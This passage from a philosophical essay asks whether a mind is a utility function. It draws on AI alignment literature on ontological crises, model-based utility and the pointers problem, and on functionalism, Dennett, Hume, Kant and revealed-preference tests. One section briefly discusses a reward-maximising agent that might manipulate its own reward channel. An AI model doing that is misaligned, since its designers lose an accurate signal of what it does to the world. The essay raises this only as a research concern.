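Having the concept *plague* doesn't mean wanting plague. One could reverse the sign of the function for people who dread plague, but then the concept would depend on their attitude. A doctor who becomes so depressed that she no longer cares whether there is an outbreak can still diagnose the disease and predict how it will spread, so she hasn't lost the concept.

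*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes expected utility as combining an agent's utility function, which is evaluative, with its model of the world, which is descriptive. The doctor used her concept both to work out what would happen if the fever spread and to say what she wanted to prevent. Only the second use involves a utility function, and she could stop using the concept that way and still use it to make predictions.

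Concepts also combine. From *tea* and *milk* we get *tea with milk*, and for Boolean functions this is simple multiplication, since the product is 1 only if both parts are 1. Multiplication doesn't work for utility functions. Adding 1 to the function for *tea* leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but it changes the product:

| Cup | *tea* × *milk* | (*tea* + 1) × *milk* |
|---|---|---|
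| Tea and milk | 1 | 2 |
| Milk only | 0 | 1 |
| Tea only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The first product ranks a cup of milk and an empty cup equally, and the second ranks the milk higher. So preferences for tea and for milk don't determine a preference for the combination, whereas the concepts *tea* and *milk* do determine *tea with milk*. Wellman and Doyle found a related problem in planning programs, which often split a combined goal into parts and pursue each part. Someone can want tea with milk without wanting milk. Wellman and Doyle prove that the parts of a goal need not be goals, and conclude that we can infer little about preferences over the parts of a composite proposition from preferences over the whole.

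Relations need even more structure. "Dave is taller than Cathy" and "Cathy is taller than Dave" contain the same concepts but assign Dave and Cathy different roles. A function could take the ordered pair (Dave, Cathy) as its input and return 1, but the roles would then come from the pair, not the score. Words like "every" and "some" raise a similar problem. If three children have each read only one book, and each a different one, then "every child has read some book" is true and "there is some book that every child has read" is false. Each sentence is true in some set of outcomes, so each could be a goal. But the scores don't show how the sentences are built. People who understand both sentences generally also understand "no child has read every book", while someone who knew only the scores couldn't construct it.

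*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a similar point about concepts we use to evaluate things. Judging whether a research paper is *novel* requires comparing it with what the field already knows. Judging whether an action is *helpful* requires estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. Judging whether an action is *universalizable* requires imagining everybody doing it. The paper infers that minds need a rich "language of thought", in which concepts are procedures built out of other concepts. Each procedure may produce a number, but most of the concept is in the steps a mind takes to produce it.

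### What a utility function is about

Another objection to the identity is that a utility function is defined over things a mind already has concepts for, so it can't be what those concepts are made of. Maya, for example, had to be able to think about Athens, Bergen and Cardiff before she could rank them. The problem becomes practical when the concepts change.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which in turn depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its ontology at all. Its utility function no longer tells it how to value anything until someone translates the function into the new terms.

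He tries a translation method on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and it can move left or right. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method looks for a map from the new cells to the old ones, and another map back, that make the two models agree as closely as possible. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the result of a move there and translates the answer back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same sights. de Blanc's program searched for such maps ten times from random starting points, and the best result was:

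| New cell | Old cell | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

Suppose, in a variation that is not in the paper, that the agent originally wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. It might have thought of this cell as *third from the left* or as *next to the right end*. In the old corridor, both concepts give the same utility function (0, 0, 1, 0), but in the new corridor they pick out different cells. The map above gives a utility of 1 to the cell next to the right end and about 0.5 to the third from the left, but only because of how the two models fit together. The agent's original utility function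 doesn't include which concept the agent was using, so it favours neither cell.

One way to avoid such crises is to define utility over the agent's own sensations, which stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent may try to manipulate.

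In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) wanted to prevent this kind of manipulation. His agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model. The designer has to write the utility function before this model exists, so it is a specification to match against whatever the agent learns. His example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent can't use this function until it can recognise John Smith and tell whether he is healthy. If nothing in its model matches, it fails or keeps looking.

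Hibbard gives a small example of an environment with three true-or-false variables, two of which the agent can observe. Apart from occasional random disturbances, these two variables repeat a seven-step sequence. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of seven steps, so the agent infers a third variable. The agent's utility function gives 1 when one of its actions matches "the environment variable that is not observed". This phrase refers to nothing in the agent's model until the agent infers the third variable, and it would have been ambiguous if the agent had inferred two hidden variables.

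The agent can also feed itself false observations, but Hibbard shows that it won't, because they would make it worse at guessing the hidden variable. He distinguishes three situations by how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows all of it and can write the utility function in advance. In the physical world, the designer knows enough to write specifications. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, he says, a model-based utility function is impossible.

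The same difficulty arises when one agent tries to serve another. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, finds it even when the person being served is an ideal expected utility maximiser. The person's utility depends mostly on latent variables, which they infer using their model of the world instead of observing directly. People care about rocks, trees and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They may want someone who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, though they will never find out. They may also care about things that don't exist. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, not just to seem happy, and it's unclear what a machine should do for this person if there are no ghosts.

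Wentworth says the machine faces a dilemma. If it adopts the person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong. If it uses a better model, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. He thinks there is hope in some cases. *Tree*, for example, corresponds to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, which even an alien with a very different view of the world could notice. He thinks the main difficulty is finding what, if anything, a person's concepts refer to, and that the values themselves are the easier part.

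A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* sketched a mathematical answer. The person starts with a basic model vague enough to fit many possible worlds. Each detailed theory they might come to believe includes a map from its own states to the states of the basic model, and each of its states gets the utility of the basic state it maps to. The person can then learn new physics and keep their utility function, because they only ever consider theories that have such a map. This may well be a workable design for an agent. But it preserves the utility function by permanently fixing a set of basic concepts, so it supports the view that the function depends on the concepts.

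The objection doesn't cover every utility function. A newborn may prefer sweet tastes to bitter ones without having any concept of food, and the robot vacuum in the cupboard could have ranked *clear* above *bump* without any concept of a wall. Preferences like these might even help to produce concepts later. For example, an infant that likes being warm might learn to recognise blankets, and its utility function would then be among the causes of its concept *blanket*. But the utility function still wouldn't be the concept, because the child will go on using the concept on hot days, when it doesn't want to be warmer.

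### Demski's alternative to complete worlds

A defender could try to put the concepts inside the utility function. If the function took a complete physical description of the universe as its input, the mind wouldn't need concepts beforehand. The function would have to compute which arrangements of particles count as people, trees or happiness.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues against this view, which he calls "reductive utility." It holds that an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, that its utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and that a computer could calculate that number to any precision. Demski points out that if someone cares about beauty and consciousness, such a function has to contain a detector for each. This is the closest that concepts come to being part of a utility function.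 But two people could have the same beauty detector and care about beauty to different degrees, so the detector and the utility are different things.

His example of a preference the view excludes involves a button that an agent may press on any day. Pressing it has a utility of 10, and never pressing it has a utility of −10. To calculate the utility of a complete history, a program would search through the days for a press. If the agent never presses the button, the search never ends, so the program never returns −10. The preference seems perfectly understandable, but no computer can calculate it from complete histories.

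Demski prefers to start with what the agent can think about. He follows Jeffrey and Bolker's theory in assigning utilities to events, such as *it rains in Bergen*, without assuming that there are complete worlds. It might always be possible to describe an event in more detail. Maya, who values a week in Bergen at 0.7, could divide it into a dry week worth 0.9 and an equally likely wet one worth 0.5. She could then divide the wet week by whether the museums are open, but she never has to describe the entire universe. Tables and chairs have the same status in her beliefs as quarks, because she infers all of them from experience.

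The agent can now update its expected utility for the button without ever examining an infinite history. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it will ever press the button, with 25% for the first day, 12.5% for the second, and so on, halving each day. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the chance that it will ever press falls to one third, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, they fall to one fifth and −6. Demski notes that an agent like this would press the button at once.

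He calls his position conservative, and it accepts much of expected utility theory. Agents still have numbers for how good things are, and these numbers must be consistent with each other and with the agent's probabilities. But he gives up the idea that the numbers come from a function over complete worlds. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. In the version he favours, the agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through bets, and he thinks no utility function is needed.

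A critical review on the same page agrees that agents need some way to value things when their ontology changes, but says that Demski only hints at one and would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how an agent revises their desirability after an observation. The reviewer also doubts that events make everything computable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed if the program halts. Anyone can simulate this one day at a time, but no program can calculate the probability that the button will ever be pressed. Demski later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration. His claim that beliefs and utilities can both be about events doesn't depend on whether anyone needs uncomputable utilities.

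His critics may be right about the mathematics, but that would not show that a concept is a utility function. If an agent assigns utility to events it can conceive of, it needs concepts to assign any utility at all. Maya needed the concept *rain* to distinguish a wet week in Bergen from a dry one, and the concept was the same whichever week she preferred.

### Thick concepts and reasons

The concept *rain* describes something without evaluating it. A concept is more plausibly a utility function if it does both, as *honesty*, *beauty* and *health* do. Philosophers call such concepts thick. Someone who calls a remark honest describes how it relates to what the speaker believes, and usually approves of it as well. Concepts such as *good* and *preferable* are called thin because they describe little about what a thing is like.

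*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a utility number can't capture a concept like this, because it records that someone ranks one option above another but not why. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give examples of the missing reasons: a person may value honesty because it enables trust, family as part of a flourishing life, or health in order to be there for their children. They also describe two communities that disagree about free speech. One says that it helps people find the truth, and the other says that dignity and safety come first. If we record only that the groups rank the options differently, a disagreement they could keep arguing about looks like a difference in taste.

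Reasons also affect what people do next. Suppose Nadia and Omar have always told their friends the truth, and the same utility function fits everything they have said. Nadia is honest because she thinks deceiving a friend is disrespectful, and Omar because he thinks lies get found out and destroy trust. If each of them could tell a convenient lie that nobody would ever discover, Nadia would still have her reason to be honest, but Omar would not.

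One could include discovery in the outcomes and give Omar a function that penalises only the lies that come to light. Edelman and colleagues allow for this when they write that utility functions have no place for justifications "without impractically large state spaces". Their objection is therefore mostly about practicality, since a large enough function could reproduce the choices that follow from a person's reasons. Omar can state his reason in one sentence, but the function would get longer with every circumstance that made a difference.

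*Accounting for Context* (2026) extends the objection to moral theories, which researchers on moral uncertainty often treat as just utility functions or preference orderings. It says that such functions can't properly represent deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and rules. If "represent" means reproducing the theory's verdicts, this is doubtful, because a function over whole histories can penalise every lie. But the function would not include the reason lying is wrong, which someone who wants advice about an unfamiliar dilemma may need.

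It is unclear how much research depends on thin representations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI systems with human values and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. But the researchers collected the papers by searching for work that cites four influential ones, at least three of which are about training systems on human preferences or feedback, so the sample was likely to include many papers that use preferences.

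The obvious reply on behalf of utility functions is that thick concepts can be inputs to them. Suppose someone scores two ways of responding to a friend's bad novel. A frank response gets 1 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness, and flattery gets 0.1 and 0.9. If honesty has a weight of 0.6 and kindness 0.4, the frank response is better:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42

*Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* develops methods for software that has to learn such inputs from the user. For example, if a car buyer wants a *safe* car, the program has to learn the buyer's concept of safety and how much it matters to the buyer. It learns only as much about the concept as it needs for a good recommendation, so what the buyer wants affects how precisely the program defines *safe*, but the concept and the utility remain separate unknowns.

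*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* grants that this reply has considerable merit but argues that it doesn't go far enough. Using weights assumes that people can always trade honesty against kindness at some rate. Such a trade may not be possible in some choices, such as whether to stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom. The weights also don't show why someone chose them. The paper proposes that people first evaluate their options by several distinct concepts, then weigh the results against each other where they can, and only then decide. This allows for results that can't be weighed against each other, and for reasons at each stage.

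In both models, a mind applies the concept of honesty before it arrives at a preference. A defender of the identity might reply that nobody fully grasps *honesty* without approving of it, so at least this concept includes a preference. Con artists make this hard to believe, because they need to judge accurately who is honest and who will expect honesty from them. They can be better at this than their victims while valuing honesty only in other people.

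## Philosophical arguments about what a mind is

Con artists have the concept of honesty without the usual preference for it, so understanding something and wanting it seem to be different parts of a mind. Anyone who holds that a mind is only a utility function has to explain why concepts, beliefs and experiences aren't additional parts. That explanation depends on several controversial claims: that a mind is whatever it does, that goals are facts about the things that have them, that reason is only a means of satisfying desires, and that a mind's preferences determine everything else mental about it.

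### Whether a mind is what it does

Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and makes people wince and want it to stop. On this view, anything with such a state is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. The claim that a mind is a utility function needs something like functionalism, because a utility function is an abstract pattern that many different things could fit. If a mind's material or inner workings also matter, a mind is more than such a pattern.

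Functionalism doesn't lead directly to a utility function, though. In *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, Koons and Pruss describe a standard way to state functionalism, using a technique from the logician Frank Ramsey. The functionalist takes a complete theory of psychology, replaces each mental term with a variable, and claims that some set of states fits the theory. For example, a tiny theory might be that dehydration causes thirst, seeing a full glass causes the belief that there is water in it, and the thirst and belief together cause drinking. In the functionalist version, there are two states, X and Y, such that dehydration causes X, seeing a full glass causes Y, and X and Y together cause drinking. The belief and the desire have separate variables.

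Koons and Pruss argue that functionalism fails if it defines the roles of mental states by what a system would do in various circumstances. Suppose a woman is wearing a bomb that would explode if she ever had a certain thought while hearing a certain sound, but this never happens. The thought and the sound together would not lead her to say what people usually say, because the bomb would kill her, but she obviously still has a mind.

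If one adds the condition that she survives, Koons and Pruss replace the bomb with a hidden manipulator who wants her to follow a script and would intervene in her brain if she were about to depart from it. She follows the script on her own, so the manipulator never does anything. What she would do no longer depends on her thoughts, yet her thoughts are the same as before. Ruling out outside interference doesn't help, because a strange brain disorder could have the same effect.

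The same problem arises if we derive a utility function from what someone would choose. Suppose Maya prefers Athens to Cardiff, but a manipulator planned to make her choose Cardiff if anyone offered her a choice between them. Nobody did. The function that fits what she would have chosen still ranks Cardiff above Athens. To get her preferences right, we have to distinguish the normal workings of her mind from interference.

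Koons and Pruss consider several ways to define "normal". It can't mean what a system usually does, because a badly injured brain may rarely or never do what it should. It can't depend on a designer's intentions for every mind, since the designer would need a mind too. A more promising definition uses evolution, so that a state's normal effect could be whatever helped the organism's ancestors to survive. But then the first animal with the brain structures for consciousness wouldn't have been conscious, because those structures hadn't helped any of its ancestors. Its children would have been conscious, because the structures had helped their parent to reproduce. Koons and Pruss conclude that functionalists need Aristotle's idea that things have natures that direct them towards particular effects.

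They concede that a functionalist could leave "normal" undefined. That seems reasonable, since doctors can tell a healthy heart from a diseased one without a theory of what makes a heart healthy. The objection is stronger against anyone who, like Samuelson, wants preferences to be only a summary of choices.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a version of functionalism that suits the identity claim better. He thinks a brain's beliefs, desires and intelligence depend only on what outputs it would send to the body for any given inputs from the senses, not on the wiring in between. His main example is Blockhead, a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block in which a computer replaces a person's brain and runs an enormous workbook of spreadsheets. When signals arrive from the senses, the computer finds them in the first column of the open sheet. The second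 column gives the signals to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the next sheet to open. The sheets make the body behave exactly as it would have with its original brain. Block thinks Blockhead has the intelligence of a toaster, but Pelczar thinks it has the same beliefs and desires as the original person.

Pelczar gives two main arguments:

- Beliefs and desires are the features that directly cause the behaviour we take as evidence of a mind. The features that directly cause this behaviour are the brain's input-output properties, so beliefs and desires are input-output properties.
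- Natural selection favoured our ancestors' brains mainly for their cognitive abilities. It also favoured them mainly for making bodies respond usefully to their surroundings, which again depends on inputs and outputs.

Pelczar's opponents can answer that thinking is the internal process that produces the right outputs, much as digestion is what happens inside the stomach. Pelczar accepts that his arguments alone don't exclude this answer, but he thinks nobody has given a good reason to believe it. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that Blockhead can't adapt as people do, because someone wrote down all its responses in advance. Pelczar replies that which sheet is open depends on everything that has happened to Blockhead so far. He adds that he would still have a mind even if a demon had written down all his brain's possible responses before he was born.

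Blockhead's workbook is a policy, and Dewey's proof turns any policy into a utility function. If Pelczar is right, that function determines all of Blockhead's beliefs as well as its desires, but only because it contains the whole policy. It doesn't describe what Blockhead wants in any ordinary sense. Maya's three numbers for Athens, Bergen and Cardiff do describe what she wants in that sense, but they don't determine any of her beliefs.

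### Whether goals are facts

The identity claim also assumes that having a certain utility function is a fact about a mind, not just a convenient way to describe it. Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known attempt to connect these two ideas. To take this stance, we work out what a system should believe given its situation and what it should want given its needs, then predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett also described a design stance, in which we assume only that something will work as intended. For example, we can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it.

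In one of Dennett's examples, Martians can predict the movements of every particle on Earth. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human observer predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, but only through a gigantic calculation. If they never use the intentional stance, they won't understand how the human did it so easily. Dennett concluded that they would be missing a real pattern, and that anything we can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

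Critics reply that a successful description need not identify what produces the behaviour. An e-flux essay (2026) concludes, "Formal equivalence is not causal identity." Discussing an early mathematical model of neural networks, it points out that a network can behave purposively because its organisation tends towards a certain condition, without representing that condition as a reason for acting.

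In their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask whether Stockfish, a chess program, really wants to win, and reply, "That's between you and your dictionary." The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether a system wants things affects what we should predict. This doesn't seem true of Stockfish's moves, which anyone can predict by supposing that it wants to win. The objection is more plausible away from the board, where a person who badly wants to win a tournament might practise, skip a party or bribe an opponent, and Stockfish does none of these things. Dennett could accept this point, since by his own test the person has a much richer set of desires than the program.

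Dennett can say that goals are real without finding a utility function inside anyone's head. But his intentional stance predicts behavior from goals and beliefs together. To predict that a husband will bring home a bottle of wine, an observer has to know that he wants to please his wife and that he believes she asked for wine. So if predictive success makes desires real, it makes beliefs real too.

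### Hume and Kant on reason

In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." The philosopher Julian Baggini thinks "slave" was hyperbole, because Hume strongly favoured reason and used it to attack superstition. On Baggini's reading, Hume meant that reason can show us how to act only if the passions supply a goal.

If Hume was right, reasoning never changes what someone ultimately wants. It can show a traveller that the bridge is closed, but not that the town on the other side isn't worth visiting, unless the visit would frustrate some other desire. This supports the specification claim, on which two ideal reasoners with the same evidence could differ only in what they want. It doesn't support the identity claim, because a mind as Hume describes it still contains beliefs about the world as well as desires.

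Immanuel Kant thought that reason could judge a person's goals as well as the means to them. In a famous example, someone who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. Kant asks whether he could want everyone to act on the same principle. If everyone did, nobody would believe such promises, and the plan would fail. The borrower can therefore see that the plan is wrong without asking how much he wants the money. If Kant is right, a person's goals are partly a product of reasoning, and the utility function can't be the starting point for everything else in the mind.

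The philosopher Sasha Mudd defends Kant in a 2026 essay for *Aeon*, from which Science and Culture quotes several passages. She describes a lecture in which a computer scientist said that language models optimise and get better at it through experience, and that this is intelligence. Mudd thinks this revives Hume's view and leaves out the ability to ask whether an end "is worthy of us in the first place". She also writes that a rational being, unlike a mechanical one, can act for the sake of a future it has imagined, such as a friendship repaired or a law reformed.

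The ability to imagine the future doesn't distinguish Kant's view from Hume's. A person with the kind of mind Hume describes can picture a repaired friendship, want it, and work out how to achieve it, and a chess program can evaluate positions that have never occurred in any game. Mudd's point about judging ends is much stronger, because an agent that only calculates expected utility never evaluates whether its utility function is a good one.

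Hume's defenders can reply that the borrower will change his plan only if he cares about being consistent or fair, and that such caring is a desire. This reply is hard to refute or confirm, because they can add a new desire whenever someone acts on a moral judgement, much as one can write a trivial utility function for any behaviour. To test the reply, the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as evidence of a desire, apart from the action it is supposed to explain.

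### Consciousness

Even if every belief and judgement came down to preferences, the question of what it is like to have a mind would remain. Philosophers often raise it by imagining zombies, beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. A person and their zombie twin would make the same choices, so the same utility functions would fit both. If zombies are possible, a utility function leaves out consciousness.

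Pelczar argues that consciousness always accompanies the right pattern of inputs and outputs as a matter of natural law, though he agrees that it isn't identical to any such pattern. He adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers. In Pelczar's version, someone called Blocky has an ordinary brain, except that a workbook of spreadsheets replaces the visual cortex and exchanges the same signals with the rest of the brain. A switch can swap the workbook for a real visual cortex and back.

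1. Suppose that the workbook produces no visual experience. Then flipping the switch back and forth makes Blocky's visual experience appear and disappear.
2. The inputs and outputs of his brain as a whole stay the same. If beliefs depend only on these, Blocky continues to believe that his vision is steady.
3. No sane and sober person could be wrong about such a dramatic change.
4. So the workbook must produce the same experience as the real visual cortex.

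If the second step is right, the third is doubtful, because Blocky would believe that his vision was steady whatever the switch did to his experience. His belief is therefore poor evidence of whether his experience changed.

Pelczar's conclusion would also leave consciousness as something extra, as thunder is to lightning. A law of nature connects the two, but a complete account of a storm has to mention both. He adds that if zombies are impossible, arguments like his would support identifying consciousness with inputs and outputs. Even then, a person looking at a grey wall sees grey whether or not they care what colour it is.

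### Whether people can want anything but experiences

A defender of the identity claim might try to put experience inside the utility function. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (de Blanc, 2009) examines an argument for doing this. According to the argument, the outside world affects a person's decisions only through their state of mind, so a utility function must score states of mind, and people can choose only between experiences they anticipate. If so, someone who would die to save others must expect a few moments of satisfaction that outweigh the rest of their life.

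de Blanc replies that this confuses the mind that makes the decision with the future mind it imagines. A person considering a plan imagines the futures that might result, and all this imagining happens in their mind. But they can score those futures by anything in them, including how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream. Such scores satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms just as well as scores for pleasure and pain.

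A commenter gave an example in which experience and reality come apart. Your best friend is dying, and you can choose one of two pills:

| | What happens to your friend | What you believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pill A | recovers | your friend died |
| Pill B | dies | your friend recovered and lives far away |

Pill B would even make you hallucinate pleasant conversations from time to time. If people cared only about their own experiences, they would choose pill B, but the commenter expects most people to choose pill A. A defender of the argument can say that choosing pill A feels better at the moment of choice. That may be true, but it would feel better because the friend is going to live, so the person still wants the friend to live.

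Another commenter objected that utility is still a function of perceptions, because agents only have access to their own perceptions. Someone who wants their friend to be healthy, for example, has to work out from perceptions whether the friend is healthy. The evidence does come from perceptions, but these are the ones a person has before choosing, while the argument that de Blanc rejects is about the experiences they will have afterwards. Someone can use present perceptions to predict that pill A will save a friend, and choose it even though their later experiences will be miserable. To do so, they need a picture of the world as well as a preference about it.

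### Haas's evaluative mind

*The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) presents the most substantial position close to the identity claim. She argues that philosophers have focused on thinking and neglected valuation, the process by which a mind continually assesses things as better or worse. Most of this happens automatically, below the level at which people act for reasons.

Haas takes her model from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from value. The reward of a state is how desirable it is in itself, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, given how the agent will act. For Haas, drinking coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans is valuable only because it leads to coffee.

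An agent can learn these values by correcting each prediction with the next one. Haas borrows an example about a weather forecaster who says on Monday that there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and lowers this to 60% on Tuesday. The forecaster doesn't have to wait until Saturday to learn something. The change itself is a reason to make lower Monday forecasts in similar weeks. A simple form of the rule is:

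V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate for a state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward received on the way, and α sets how quickly the estimate changes. Suppose that drinking the coffee gives a reward of 1, α is 0.5, and all the estimates start at 0. After each morning, they are:

| Morning | Whole beans | Ground coffee | Full cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
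| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Value spreads backwards from the cup to the beans. Neuroscientists have found signals in the brain that resemble these corrections, which is one reason Haas thinks the model applies to living minds.

Haas argues that valuation helps the mind select what to perceive, attend to, remember and do. When an experimenter shows a different image to each eye, people see the two images alternately. They tend to see an image more if it is associated with a reward, and less if it is associated with a punishment. Haas says this is hard to explain with a rival theory, that the brain mainly predicts its sensory input. Rewards also help people remember to do things later, and people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward system, tend to be worse at this.

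Haas defends only what she calls the weaker thesis, that valuation is ubiquitous in the mind. Researchers could disprove it by finding enough cases of mental selection in which valuation plays no part. She declines to defend the stronger claim that valuation guides all selection. A single exception would refute that claim, and she expects some abilities to be by-products of evolution that don't depend on valuation. She also declines to defend another stronger claim, that valuation is prior to perception and thought, so that people have the memories and beliefs they do because of what they assess as better or worse. Haas considers this unfalsifiable because one can describe any mental phenomenon as maximising reward.

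Her weaker thesis is that the mind performs computations about what is better or worse as well as about what is the case. This is much weaker than saying that the mind is a utility function. For example, valuation can favour one of two images only after the eyes have supplied them.

The distinction between reward and value widens the gap between Haas's view and the claim that a mind is a utility function. Haas describes a newcomer to London who is travelling from Green Park to Russell Square and learns that Holborn station is under renovation. A route through Holborn becomes less valuable to her, although her destination hasn't changed. Much of the valuation that Haas finds throughout the mind likewise includes what a person has learned about the world, so its presence everywhere doesn't show that a mind could consist of desires alone.

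### Utility as a convenient fiction

Haas's theory gives valuation a real role in the mind, but it doesn't follow that a single utility function underlies it. The Wayward Axolotl's *A Critique of “Utility”* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, argues that none does, and calls utility "a convenient fiction". The author thinks people imagine value as a substance that things contain in different amounts. The essay considers reproductive success, desire, pleasure, work and money as ways to define this amount, and rejects all five.

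Desire seems the best candidate for a utility function, but the author points out that desires come and go. A hungry person wants a hamburger when passing a McDonald's but a sandwich when at home. Someone who wants to buy a house loses that desire once they own one, and wants to repair the roof instead. The author concludes that the brain produces desires on the spot from current motives, circumstances and learned attachments, and has no function that assigns a number to every possible state of the world.

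Changing desires don't rule out a stable utility function. If having no house is worth 0, one is worth 10 and two are worth 10.5, a person will want a first house badly and hardly want a second. In the author's money example, a man spends $500 a month on food and $500 on entertainment, but after losing $500 of income he gives up only the entertainment. The author takes this to show that spending doesn't measure value. It doesn't measure total value, but economists would say it reflects how much he gains from spending a little more on each, which is also compatible with a utility function over everything he buys.

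The essay is more persuasive on the difference between control and measurement. A speedometer measures a car's speed, while the accelerator pedal helps to control it. The author thinks that psychological value is like the pedal, because it produces action and doesn't measure an amount of anything outside the head. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require such an amount. But the analogy is a problem for the claim that utility is the whole mind, since a pedal can't move a car without an engine, wheels and a driver. Experiments would have to settle whether the brain improvises its desires, and the essay supports its answer only with everyday examples.

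### Levin's engineering test

The biologist Michael Levin, who studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies, thinks experiments can settle these disputes. He treats a claim about what kind of mind something has as a claim about which tools work best for predicting and controlling it. We have to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but we can change what a thermostat does by resetting its target temperature. We can train a dog with rewards and persuade a person with reasons. Experiments show which tool gives the most control for the least effort, so Levin argues that we shouldn't conclude without testing that cells or machines have no goals.

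This test counts fairly clearly against the claim that a mind is just a utility function. If a mind were only that, the only tool anyone would need to influence it would be one that changed what it wanted. Suppose Maya is waiting for the Athens airport train on platform 4, and it leaves from platform 6. Offering her $100 to catch the train won't help, because she already wants to catch it, but telling her the right platform will. Even a thermostat can be controlled in more than one way, since holding a candle to its sensor makes the room colder without changing the target.

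Levin's test therefore counts against the claim without settling whether functionalism is true or zombies are possible. This improves on arguing about definitions. The complaint about metaphysics is partly fair, because much of what people want from a theory of goals is practical and doesn't require deciding what a mind ultimately is.

But the test still involves metaphysics, because the best tool depends partly on who is using it. Dennett's Martians could predict Maya from her particles, so they would have no practical need to attribute beliefs or desires to her. Either she has a mind only relative to observers like us, or whether she has one doesn't depend on which tools anyone needs. Levin accepts that the answer can depend on the observer, but that is a philosophical position that no experiment on Maya could establish.

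The test also needs some idea of how its subject normally works. If the manipulator in Koons and Pruss's example were standing by, every attempt to persuade the woman to leave her script would fail, and an experimenter might conclude that reasons have no effect on her. The test also can't distinguish Blockhead from the person it replaced, because the same rewards and reasons work on both. Pelczar would say that their beliefs and desires don't differ, while Block would say that the test misses a real difference, because Blockhead has no more intelligence than a toaster.

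Consciousness creates the most serious difficulty. A surgeon may be able to predict and control every movement of a patient who has been given a paralysing drug, and still not know whether the anaesthetic has worked. If the patient is awake and in pain, that is a fact about their mind that the surgeon's control of their body doesn't reveal. Brain monitors or questions after the operation may provide evidence of the pain, but the pain was already there, whether or not anyone could use it to predict or control what the patient did.

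## Experiments on human choice and on the brain

The representation claim is about choices, which can be observed, so experiments can test it as long as the utility function depends only on the options the experimenter offers. For example, people's choices might not fit any utility function over the contents of a shopping basket. But a function over whole histories, like Dewey's, would fit any result.

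### Checking purchases for cycles

Suppose Maya spends $10 a week at a café, and the prices change from one week to the next:

| Week | Coffee | Cake | Maya buys | Cost of week 1 basket | Cost of week 2 basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 cakes | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 cakes | $8 | $10 |

In week 1, she could have bought the week 2 basket and had $2 left for more coffee. She didn't, so if she likes having more of both goods, she must prefer the week 1 basket. By the same reasoning, her purchase in week 2 shows that she prefers the week 2 basket. No function of coffees and cakes can score each basket above the other.

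Economists call this a revealed-preference test. Let xᵢ be the basket she buys at prices pᵢ. Her purchase reveals a direct preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if she could have afforded xⱼ at the time:

pᵢ · xᵢ ≥ pᵢ · xⱼ

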